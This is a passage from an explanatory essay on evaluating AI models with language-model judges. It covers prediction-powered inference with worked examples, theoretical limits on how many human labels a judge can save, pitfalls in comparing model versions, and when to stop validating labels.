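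Outside anchors also reduce relevance. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a program can check, which in practice means programming and mathematics. Progress on these tasks may overstate progress elsewhere. METR has therefore added open-ended tasks, but people have to score them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

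### Evaluators from outside the company

METR doesn't sell the models it tests, so it has less reason than their developers to want a flattering result. But having independent interests doesn't guarantee that an evaluator's errors are independent. If a developer and an outside evaluator grade answers with the same language model, their reports will agree wherever that model is wrong. Even when all nine judges in Kohli's study gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

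Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, published in November 2026, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Readers can't check the redacted parts, so they have to trust METR's judgment of them.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Good labels are expensive and judges' verdicts are cheap. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines them. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge is off on average:

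corrected rate = judge's average + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

The judge's average comes from all the answers, and the correction comes from the labelled ones.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People then label another 200 chosen at random from the same source, and find that the judge wrongly passed 35 of them and wrongly failed 5. Its pass count on the sample is too high by 35 − 5 = 30, or 15 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate for the 10,000 answers is 65%.

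The result has two sources of random error, one for each sample. Using the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, its variance is

(0.80 × 0.20) / 10,000 + (0.175 + 0.025 − 0.15²) / 200 = 0.00090

The square root gives a standard error of 0.030. The 200 labels alone would give √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 0.034. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improves precision about as much as adding 50 more labels would.

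Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 200 human labels, so even a million verdicts from the judge would leave a standard error of about 0.030. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the human labels. In this example the best weight is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 0.028.

Neither version assumes the judge is accurate. If its verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the refined version would give them a weight near zero. But both assume that the labelled answers are a fair sample of the answers being graded. If people had labelled only short answers, the correction would account only for the judge's errors on short answers.

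An older method works backwards from the judge's overall pass rate and its error rates, as in the calculation of Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Here it also gives 65%, but its standard error of 0.052 is larger than the standard error without a judge. The judge passes 96% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the method divides by the difference between those rates, which magnifies any error in estimating them. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this method.

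### At most twice the labels

A better judge would save more labels, but the saving is limited when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) first show why such a judge needs correcting. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those and another 5% right, and model B gets those and another 15% right, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. When a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model wrong, and when both are wrong, it marks the model right. The judge therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, which ranks the better model lower.

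Correcting the judge with labels fixes the ranking, and the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

In the example above, ρ² is about 0.30, so 200 labels can be worth at most about 287. Their main theorem shows that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed.

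A simple case shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a model fails on a share f of questions, and the judge makes just as many mistakes as the model. The most useful judge of this kind catches every failure and spends all its mistakes on rejecting good answers. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and

ρ² = (1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))

If the model fails 10% of the time, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. As failures become rarer, ρ² approaches one half but never reaches it.

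The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the method is unbiased, and that people label a uniform random sample. It also compares how often the judge is right with how often the model is, which makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. A judge can save more labels when checking is much easier than answering, as with the integrals that Simonds and colleagues used, or when the judge is strong and the model is weak. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. In the worked example, the judge errs on 20% of answers and the model on 35%, so this limit is 3.5, but the actual gain can't exceed 1.43 because so many of the judge's mistakes are wrong answers that it passes.

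The limit on prediction-powered inference still holds when the judge can express degrees of confidence. Choosing more cleverly which questions to label, for instance by sampling easy and hard ones separately, could in principle beat the limit, but rarely did in the experiments. On the exam benchmark MMLU, pass-or-fail verdicts cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

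High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any labels. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of its answers at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time and have the correct average. But it saves no labels, because its verdicts have zero correlation with the truth.

### Comparing two versions

Developers often care more about whether a new version is better than the old one than about either version's score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to this question for machine translation. The share of human labels that an automatic score can save is roughly the squared correlation, across sentences, between the difference in two systems' human ratings and the difference in their automatic scores. Because the correlation is squared, a score that reliably favors the translation people rate lower saves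 as many labels as one that favors the higher-rated translation equally reliably.

Li finds that a judge usually saves less labelling when the goal is to compare two versions of a model than when it is to score one. The two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, and only the tasks where they differ show which is better. If the judge's errors on the two versions are unrelated, the extra value it adds to each label is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two versions' results. When r is 0.7, a gain of 43% falls to 13%. In Li's data on coding agents, with 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval around the estimated difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

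Measuring the judge's errors once, on the old version, and reusing the figures for the new one can be worse than making no correction. Li tested this on 20 pairs of coding agents, with program tests as the reference. The error in the estimated difference between agents was 3.8 percentage points without any correction and 19.5 points with the reused one. Reusing the figures assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, but the judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight agent set-ups, the rank correlation between capability and these false acceptances was 0.94.

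The old correction did so much harm because it magnified the error from the judge's greater leniency. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the old version's right patches and 60% of its wrong ones. The new version is right 60% of the time, and the judge still passes 95% of its right patches but now passes 70% of its wrong ones. That leniency adds 4 points to the new version's pass rate. The old correction divides those 4 points by the difference between 95% and 60%, so it overstates how often the new version is right by about 11 points.

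Some teams check for problems by having the judge grade the same fixed set of labelled answers every month. Li points out that this can detect a change in the judge but not in the outputs it grades, so people also need to label some of the new version's own output. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rankings in which the evaluator decides as it goes which comparisons to send to people. The share sent to people could fall to zero only if the judge were perfect.

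### Where to stop

All these methods bring the judge's results closer to the labels, whether or not the labels are right. If the people in the worked example mark a tenth of wrong answers as correct, a true rate of 61% will look like 65%, and the standard error will not reflect the mistake. A more careful panel could check their labels, but the panel's own judgements could then be questioned in the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with a measure they regard as already validated. Requiring every measure in the chain to be validated first leads back to the problem of the criterion.

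People do stop checking, and they can have a good reason to. The general doubt that the labellers might be wrong applies to any labellers, including whoever would check them, so it doesn't suggest what to do next. People can test a more specific doubt, such as that the labellers could see which company's model wrote each answer. Somebody can hide the names, have 50 answers labelled again and see whether the verdicts change. Once people have tested the specific doubts, another round of checking with nothing particular in mind is unlikely to be worth the effort.

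How much to invest in better labels also depends on the size of the other errors. With 200 labels, the standard error is about 3 points, so a 1-point bias in the labels matters little, and the money would be better spent on more labels. With 20,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and the same bias becomes the largest error in the result. The stakes matter as well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that a judge's ratings may replace human ones when the property is well defined and mistakes do little harm, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for subjects such as mental health.

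The weakness of this rule is that people may have no specific doubts because they haven't looked for any. The BIPM missed the error in its working kilograms until it compared them with the prototype. Acting on a doubt can also create a new problem. RewardBench restricted the length of the better answer in each pair out of concern that reward models might simply prefer long answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time on the finished benchmark.

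Outsiders found that flaw because the benchmark was public. Chen, Chen and colleagues ask the makers of such benchmarks to publish how they obtained each label, so that others can look for flaws the makers missed. It is more reasonable to stop checking once people with different suspicions have been able to test them. Even then, stopping is reasonable only for the systems they examined, since a new model may make convincing mistakes of a kind no labeller has seen.
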